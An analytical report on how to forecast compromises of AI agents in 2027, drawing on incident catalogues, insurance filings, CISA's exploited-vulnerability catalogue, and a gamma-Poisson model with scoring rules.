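Insurers use the term accumulation for many losses that stem from a common cause. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September 2026 RAND report by Romanosky and Celine Robinson that lists five ways AI losses could accumulate. One is a universal attack that works on many AI systems at once, and another is dependence on the same model or cloud provider. A third is a court ruling that makes a common practice unlawful for many companies at once, which could not be predicted from vulnerability records. CyberCube, which models catastrophes for insurers, also treats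 AI as a possible single point of failure and includes supply-chain failures among its six families of AI events.

### Documented losses from agent compromises

Very few agent compromises have a published loss. Kumar and colleagues recorded real harm in 184 of their 487 events, but dropped financial loss from their analysis because too few sources gave it. Their registry gives each campaign one record, however many victims it had. The records closest to agent compromises are the 56 in which a generative agent acted during a real attack or attempt, and 44 of those involved harm. In some of these, criminals may have used an agent as their own tool.

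Wang and colleagues verified 244 incidents, of which 199 qualified for replication, and found real-world harm in 72. Only ten of the 72 involved an attacker, and two of those were prompt injections. Even if all ten had a dollar figure, they would fall far short of the 150 losses needed for a useful estimate of α.

| Event | Attacker | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers through Meta's chatbot (2026) | Yes | Up to 20,225 accounts |
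| Tokens stolen from Drift (2025) | Yes | More than 700 organisations possibly affected |
| Tampered add-on for OpenAI's Codex (2026) | Yes | Over 29,000 downloads a week, victims unknown |
| Demonstration that ran code on strangers' machines | A researcher | 16 users |
| Screenshots posted to GitHub (2026) | No | Over 13,000 images from more than 300 organisations |
| Mistaken transfer by a wallet agent | No | $441,000 |

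Only the last row gives a loss in money, and that loss happened because the agent confused the units of a token amount, not because of an attack. The other rows count accounts, organisations, downloads or machines, so a forecaster cannot add them up or fit one distribution to them. Two of the three attack figures are upper limits on the number of victims, and the third counts downloads.

Company filings, breach notices and court papers may hold figures that neither catalogue includes. But Pustozerova and colleagues found that there is no standard for reporting security incidents with AI agents, so even a victim willing to publish has no agreed way to state the loss. For now, a forecaster has to base the tail of the severity distribution on ordinary breaches and cyber losses, and use the few agent cases to check whether it is plausible.

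### What insurers' policies reveal

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate these losses, and some of their decisions are public because US states require licensed insurers to file their policy wording. According to Hinton, RAND researchers read those filings and found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them, and a larger group has policies that do not mention AI.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. RAND has no data on how many insurers adopted them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some specialty policies, which applies to any use or development of AI and even to a company's statements about it.

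Few agent compromises would cause bodily injury or property damage, so the ISO exclusions probably matter less for them than Berkley's does. Among the policies that cover AI, the one from Coalition, a cyber insurer, fits agent compromises most closely. Since March 2024 it has covered AI-related failures of computer security and fraudulent transfer instructions. Munich Re covers losses from models that perform badly or produce made-up facts, which is a different risk.

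Most owners of a compromised agent would therefore have to claim on a policy that does not mention AI. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that agents are raising new questions about what counts as a hack and when a policy should pay. These questions matter a great deal if most harmful incidents have no attacker, as in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

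These policies are weak evidence of the size of future losses, since an insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses or because it cannot predict them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* favours a structural explanation, citing a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Heavy tails and shared dependencies make losses hard both to insure and to forecast, because the average loss is unstable and many customers may claim at once.

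Insurance prices would be more informative, but few are public. RAND found no standalone AI policy filed with state regulators, so there are no public rates for the specialist policies that firms such as Armilla and AIUC sell. Premiums would also be an imperfect forecast of severity, because insurers cap what they pay on each policy. Premiums therefore don't reflect losses above the cap, which matter most to the victim.

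Insurance claims data could eventually fill the gap if insurers can identify the relevant claims. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four scenarios from a September 2026 report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using a deepfake, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. Each would involve different policies. An insurer might record a loss as a crime claim if an agent was tricked into paying a false invoice, or as a cyber claim if an agent leaked customer files, without noting in either case that an agent was involved.

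## How would one forecast agent compromises for 2027?

Most published forecasts in this area cover a much wider class of events than agent compromises, or events that nobody could count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage and mostly concerned with patterns and causes after the fact, although other safety-critical fields have forecast incidents for years. The weak points of the few existing forecasts show what a forecast for 2027 has to specify.

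### Forecasts of recorded AI incidents

The most developed model came from a forecasting hackathon hosted by the research organisation Apart Research. The team fitted it to the AI Incident Database and predicted that the database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The model starts with a Poisson regression on the annual totals, which assumes that the expected total grows by a constant factor each year. The team let that factor change in 2021, when growth picked up, and gave recent years more weight. For an unfinished year, the model scales up the count so far. If the database usually holds 40% of a year's incidents by a given month and now holds 80 incidents, the estimate is 200. A second regression divides each total among seven kinds of risk.

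A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) notes that emergency incident counts usually vary more than this. The team therefore checked the Poisson model against a negative binomial, which allows the variance to exceed the mean, and used the negative binomial in the simulations that produce its forecast ranges.

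The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, about 44% a year, with a 90% range for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The "6 to 11 times" figure compares that range with the database's 2024 total of 215. Compared with the 2025 forecast, the increase is about 4 to 8 times.

To test the model, the team hid the later years and forecast each one from the years before it. The baseline was the average of the last three years, scaled up by recent growth.

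| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 too low | About 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 too low | 21 too low |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 too low | 55 too low |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for the baseline, but the model was closer only in 2024, one of the three years tested. The team also adjusted the width of its 90% range until it covered all three results, so those results can't show whether the range is right. A range with only a 70% chance of covering each year's result would cover all three about a third of the time.

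The model forecasts database records of every kind of AI harm, and a rule keeps the total from falling. Privacy and security, the category closest to agent compromise, rises from 12 incidents in 2024 to 30 in 2025 and 53 in 2027. The other two smallest categories at least triple in 2025, probably because the method pulls small categories towards an equal share of the total.

The forecasts can already be roughly checked against the database, which grew from about 750 incidents in 2024 to more than 1,500 in 2026. The median forecasts for all of 2025 and 2026 add up to only 740, so incidents are probably being recorded faster than the model predicted, although editors also add incidents from earlier years.

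*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) made a similar projection from the OECD's monitor, which recorded over 500 incidents and hazards a month by late 2023. The paper's worst case for 2030 is more than 2,500 a month, over twelve times the hackathon team's upper bound of 2,500 for the whole year. The difference comes mostly from what the two databases collect.

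The trend can also depend on whether incidents are counted by the date they happened or the date they were reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that incidents with self-driving cars were rising by about 12% a year by incident date but declining by report date.

### Gartner and the prediction markets

The market research company Gartner has published several predictions about agents, most with a 2028 deadline. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reported the best known, that 25% of enterprise breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) gave the same percentage and year, but for breaches that come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poorly managed machine identities and access policies. Checking the later prediction would require a list of all breaches and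 an agreed cause for each.

Gartner (2026) also predicted in April that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. This prediction is more useful because it includes a starting value, and it implies that the share of affected applications would grow by about 41% a year. But to check the prediction, someone would have to define "minor" and survey companies twice using the same method. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that incidents involving custom-built AI applications would take up half of companies' incident response effort by 2028.

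Only one of these predictions has a deadline in 2027. In *Predicts 2026*, Gartner predicts that abuse of task-driven agents will cost four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems through that year. Too few agent compromises have a published loss for anyone to calculate that ratio.

These predictions can also end up in the data. The OECD's monitor created an entry for the April prediction, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), so anyone who fits a trend to the monitor's raw total is using that prediction as evidence for a new forecast.

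Prediction markets usually have much better resolution criteria. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, requires $1 billion in damage directly caused by an AI's actions and counts each death as $10 million. A break-in at a server that runs agents would not qualify, because the AI would not have caused it. In mid-2025 traders put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027, which implies a 17% chance in 2027 if no such incident happens earlier. The same calculation gives 4% for 2029 and 36% for 2030. Nothing obvious explains this jump, so the implied chances for individual years are probably mostly noise from thin trading.

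Small differences in a question's criteria can affect its forecast more than large differences in scale. *Probability of AI caused disaster* finds that market traders gave a higher probability to a question with a threshold of a million deaths than to one with a threshold of 100,000. The million-death question also counted $100 billion in economic damage, and it included misuse of AI.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) is closer to an expert assessment. It predicts that existing attack methods will become faster and easier to use between 2026 and 2028, with criminals buying AI services that adapt public exploits. That may be right, but the prediction includes no numbers that could be checked, and it concerns agents used by attackers rather than agents that are compromised.

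### Choosing a target

A checkable forecast needs a published count, a fixed definition and a date for reading the result. CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities provides the count, and CISA dates every entry. One could forecast how many vulnerabilities in a fixed list of agent products CISA will add in 2027, using the catalogue as it stands on 31 January 2028.

The date on which a forecaster reads the count matters less for KEV than for incident databases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database continually revises its totals, including those for past years.

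The list should contain software whose main purpose is to build, run or connect agents. A reasonable version has twelve items: Langflow, LiteLLM, n8n, Flowise, Dify (a platform for building AI applications), OpenClaw, PraisonAI, LangChain, Claude Code, Codex, MCPJam Inspector (a tool for testing MCP servers), and MCP's official SDKs and reference servers. Garrity names 18 AI products with flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, including eight of these twelve. Others that Garrity names, such as MLflow (a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments), don't mainly run agents.

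The list should also include products that CISA has not yet listed. At the end of 2025, a list of only CISA-listed products would have contained just Langflow, which accounted for four of the eight entries that followed in 2026. Attackers have exploited Flowise, Dify and OpenClaw, but none of the three had an entry by 30 November 2026, judging by the vendors in 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*.

The rule should also match entries by product rather than vendor. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, lists the August entry as "IBM Langflow", so a search for the vendor Langflow could miss it. The forecaster should decide in advance which borderline software to count, because adding Kestra, Starlette and Trivy would raise the 2026 count from eight to eleven and the forecast by about a third. MONAI Label is excluded because it does not run agents.

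### The gamma-Poisson model

By the end of November 2026, CISA had added at least eight flaws in these products that year, all between March and 2 September. The forecaster should recount from CISA's own file on 1 January, because each further entry would raise the forecast below by nearly 12%.

Eight entries in eleven months is a rate of 8.7 a year. If that were known to be the true rate, a Poisson distribution would give a 90% interval of 4 to 14 for 2027. But a true rate of 5 or 14 could also have produced eight entries by chance. The gamma-Poisson model deals with this by treating the rate itself as uncertain. The rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, and the count is Poisson given the rate. Averaging over all possible rates gives a negative binomial distribution:

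P(k entries) = Γ(k + r) / (k! × Γ(r)) × (r / (r + μ))^r × (μ / (r + μ))^k

Here μ is the expected count, Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and r measures how well the rate is known. The variance is μ + μ²/r, so the distribution is close to Poisson when r is large and much wider when r is small.

With y entries in t years, and a standard starting assumption that adds half an entry, the parameters are

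r = y + 0.5 and μ = (y + 0.5) / t.

For y = 8 and t = 11/12, r is 8.5 and μ is 9.3. The median forecast is 9, with a 90% interval from 3 to 17. This forecast assumes that any change in 2027 is due to chance.

### Growth, reporting and shared causes

Several things will probably change. Each can enter the model as a multiplier with an expected value, which shifts μ, and a spread c (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which lowers r:

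1 / r_new = (1 + 1/r) × (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × (1 + c₃²) − 1.

The result is approximate, because it replaces the product of several distributions with one gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance.

The first multiplier covers exposure and attackers' interest. It assumes that the rate grows by a factor of 1.5, with a spread of 40%. This is slightly above the 37% growth in all KEV additions that Hinton reported and the 41% and 44% implied by Gartner and the hackathon model, none of which measures attacks on agents. Entries for agent software went from one in 2025 to at least eight in 2026, but that rise is measured from a single entry, so it is weak evidence for another eightfold rise. More attacks also need not mean more entries, since the catalogue lists each flaw once. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collected posts in November 2026 that describe attackers still using Langflow's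 first listed flaw, eighteen months after CISA added it.

The second is the reporting probability, the p in the λp model. The assumption here is that it rises by a factor of 1.2, with a spread of 25%. It has plenty of room to rise, since the security company Miggo found that the KEV catalogue lacks 88% of exploited open-source flaws, as reported in BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*. CISA has also introduced a public form for nominating flaws. In *CISA Adds Langflow and Apex One to KEV*, Cyberbase expects the form to attract unverified submissions and add to CISA's workload, so its effect on the number of listings could be small.

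The third multiplier covers shared causes, such as one research technique that exposes flaws in several frameworks at once. It is assumed to leave the expected count unchanged and add a spread of 30%. The uneven timing of the seven attacks in PointGuard AI's tracker gives that figure some support. Clustering of that degree would add a spread of about 29% to an annual total, although six months of data can barely measure clustering. Incidents with self-driving cars showed almost none.

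| Step | Expected count | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rate of 8.7 a year | 8.7 | 9 | 4–14 |
| Uncertain rate (gamma-Poisson) | 9.3 | 9 | 3–17 |
| Assumed growth, 1.5 times | 13.9 | 12 | 3–30 |
| Assumed rise in reporting, 1.2 times | 16.7 | 14 | 3–38 |
| Assumed shared causes | 16.7 | 14 | 2–41 |

The three steps lower r from 8.5 to about 2. The forecast is 14 entries, with a 90% interval from 2 to 41. Most of that width comes from the assumptions rather than the small base. Changing the central values one at a time, with the spreads held fixed, shows which assumptions matter most.

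| Changed assumption | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 9 | 1–28 |
| Growth of 3 times | 28 | 5–81 |
| No change in reporting | 12 | 2–34 |
| Reporting doubles | 23 | 4–67 |

Growth is therefore the assumption most open to dispute. The whole catalogue provides a separate estimate. CIRCL's *KEV catalogs* showed 1,695 CISA entries in early September 2026, and there were 1,807 at the end of November. That pace would add about 465 in a year. If agent software kept its 2026 share of 2.5%, it would account for 11 or 12 of them, which is a little below the median of 14 and well inside the interval.

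### A forecast of reported compromises

A forecast of reported compromises is closer to what most readers want to know than a count of exploited flaws. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends defining the type of incident precisely before counting. It also notes that under-reporting is so widespread that a database's count is probably a reasonable lower bound on the true number, even if some cases are wrongly included.

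The forecast could target the number of separate attack campaigns in PointGuard AI's 2027 entries that meet the definition of an agent compromise, counting each campaign once regardless of how many victims it had. Seven such entries in six months give r = 7.5 and an expected 15 a year. The same assumed growth and rise in reporting increase that to 27.

The spreads have to be larger. I assume a 50% spread for reporting instead of 25%, because one vendor's staff choose the entries and could change their habits at any time. I assume another 30% for classification, because two careful readers would disagree about some entries, and the count of seven already depends on a generous reading. With growth and shared causes as before, r drops to about 1. The median is 19 and the 90% interval runs from 1 to about 80.

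The upper bound is more than four times the median, compared with about three times for KEV entries. The interval covers only reported cases. Forecasting all compromises would require dividing it by the probability that a compromise is reported, which nobody has measured. If the estimate of that probability were off by a factor of five, the whole interval would shift by the same factor.

### Scoring the forecast

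A single yes-or-no question is the easiest thing to score. The KEV forecast gives a 71% chance that 2027 will bring more than eight entries. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier = (p − outcome)².

The Brier score would be 0.08 if there were more than eight entries and 0.50 if there were not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit and penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6.

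The logarithmic score also works for the full count, using the forecast probability of the exact number observed. The table compares three of the forecasts above.

| Entries in 2027 | Known rate of 8.7 | Gamma-Poisson, no growth | With all assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

If 2027 repeats 2026, the widest forecast scores worst because it spread its probability over numbers that didn't occur. The narrow forecast scores about one point better in that case, but more than eight points worse if entries nearly triple. The choice between them depends on how likely a near-tripling is, and the score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe.

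The first column is also a baseline, in which next year is like this year. A second baseline multiplies the 2026 count by the growth of the whole catalogue, which gives about 12. A third repeats the last growth rate and gives 64. The widened forecast puts the chance of 64 or more at less than 1%. A complicated model that can't beat the first two baselines over several years isn't worth maintaining. FIRST's median for 2026 did no better than a simple growth rule.

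Measuring interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, requires many forecasts. About 18 out of twenty 90% intervals should contain the outcome, but a forecaster who publishes one interval a year would need twenty years to check this. Forecasters can collect twenty results sooner by forecasting quarterly counts for several lists, such as CISA's, VulnCheck's and ENISA's. Those results will be correlated, so they carry less information than twenty independent ones.

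### Updating during 2027

The gamma-Poisson model has a simple rule for new data. After a fraction f of the year with y entries, the new estimate of the annual rate is

(r + y) / (r/μ + f).

The starting values are r = 2 and μ = 16.7. If CISA adds seven entries by the end of March, the estimated rate rises to 24 a year and the expected total for 2027 rises to 25. Four entries leave the expected total at about 16, and none would cut it to about 4. Because r is small, three months of data count for more than the assumptions made in December. The forecast moves somewhat too far after a cluster of entries, since the rule treats one busy quarter as a lasting change in the rate.

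Reports of attacks can appear before the catalogue entries do. According to eSecurity Planet, Microsoft described break-ins through LiteLLM, Kestra and the AI search tool RAGFlow on 26 August 2026, and the security company Wiz reported attacks on its AI honeypots a day later. CISA listed flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra on 2 September. A week's notice is little help for an annual forecast, but regular reports would show whether attackers were moving to products that the catalogue does not yet cover. A first entry for Flowise, Dify or OpenClaw would be stronger evidence of such a move than a sixth entry for Langflow.

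EPSS scores for the listed products would be another signal, though a forecaster should first test them on agent software. *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* gives a score of 24.7% on 8 June 2026 for a flaw that CISA had listed as exploited in March. That score may have been reasonable, since EPSS predicts exploitation activity over the following 30 days, but a sum of such scores could be too low if attackers keep using old Langflow flaws.

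Changes at CISA should affect the forecast's reporting assumption, not its growth assumption. CISA's count would rise without any new attacks if the agency listed a batch of old flaws on one day or adopted a new rule about what evidence it accepts. If VulnCheck's count of exploited AI flaws, which was 28 in the first half of 2026, stays level while CISA's rises, better reporting is a more likely cause than an increase in attacks.

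### Figures that would narrow the interval

Growth and reporting account for most of the interval's width, so new data on them would help most. A monthly scan of reachable agent servers, done the same way each time, would replace the guess of 1.5 for growth with a measured trend in exposure. If that cut the spread of the growth assumption from 40% to 20%, r would rise from about 2 to about 3, and the upper bound would fall from 41 to about 36.

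CISA could publish how many nominations it receives through the new form and how many it rejects. It could also give the date of the first known attack beside the date of listing, which would let forecasters correct for delay. If it labelled agent software in the catalogue, forecasters would not need a separate product list or have to argue about whether Kestra and Starlette belong on it.

The main difficulty with forecasting reported compromises is that reports can arrive a year or two late. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, Sean McGregor (2026), who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, called on a NIST workshop on incident management in May to consider "nowcasting measures", which estimate the current level of incidents before all the reports are in. If records gave the dates of both the event and the report, a forecaster in January 2028 could score the 2027 forecast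 against an estimated final count instead of waiting for late reports.
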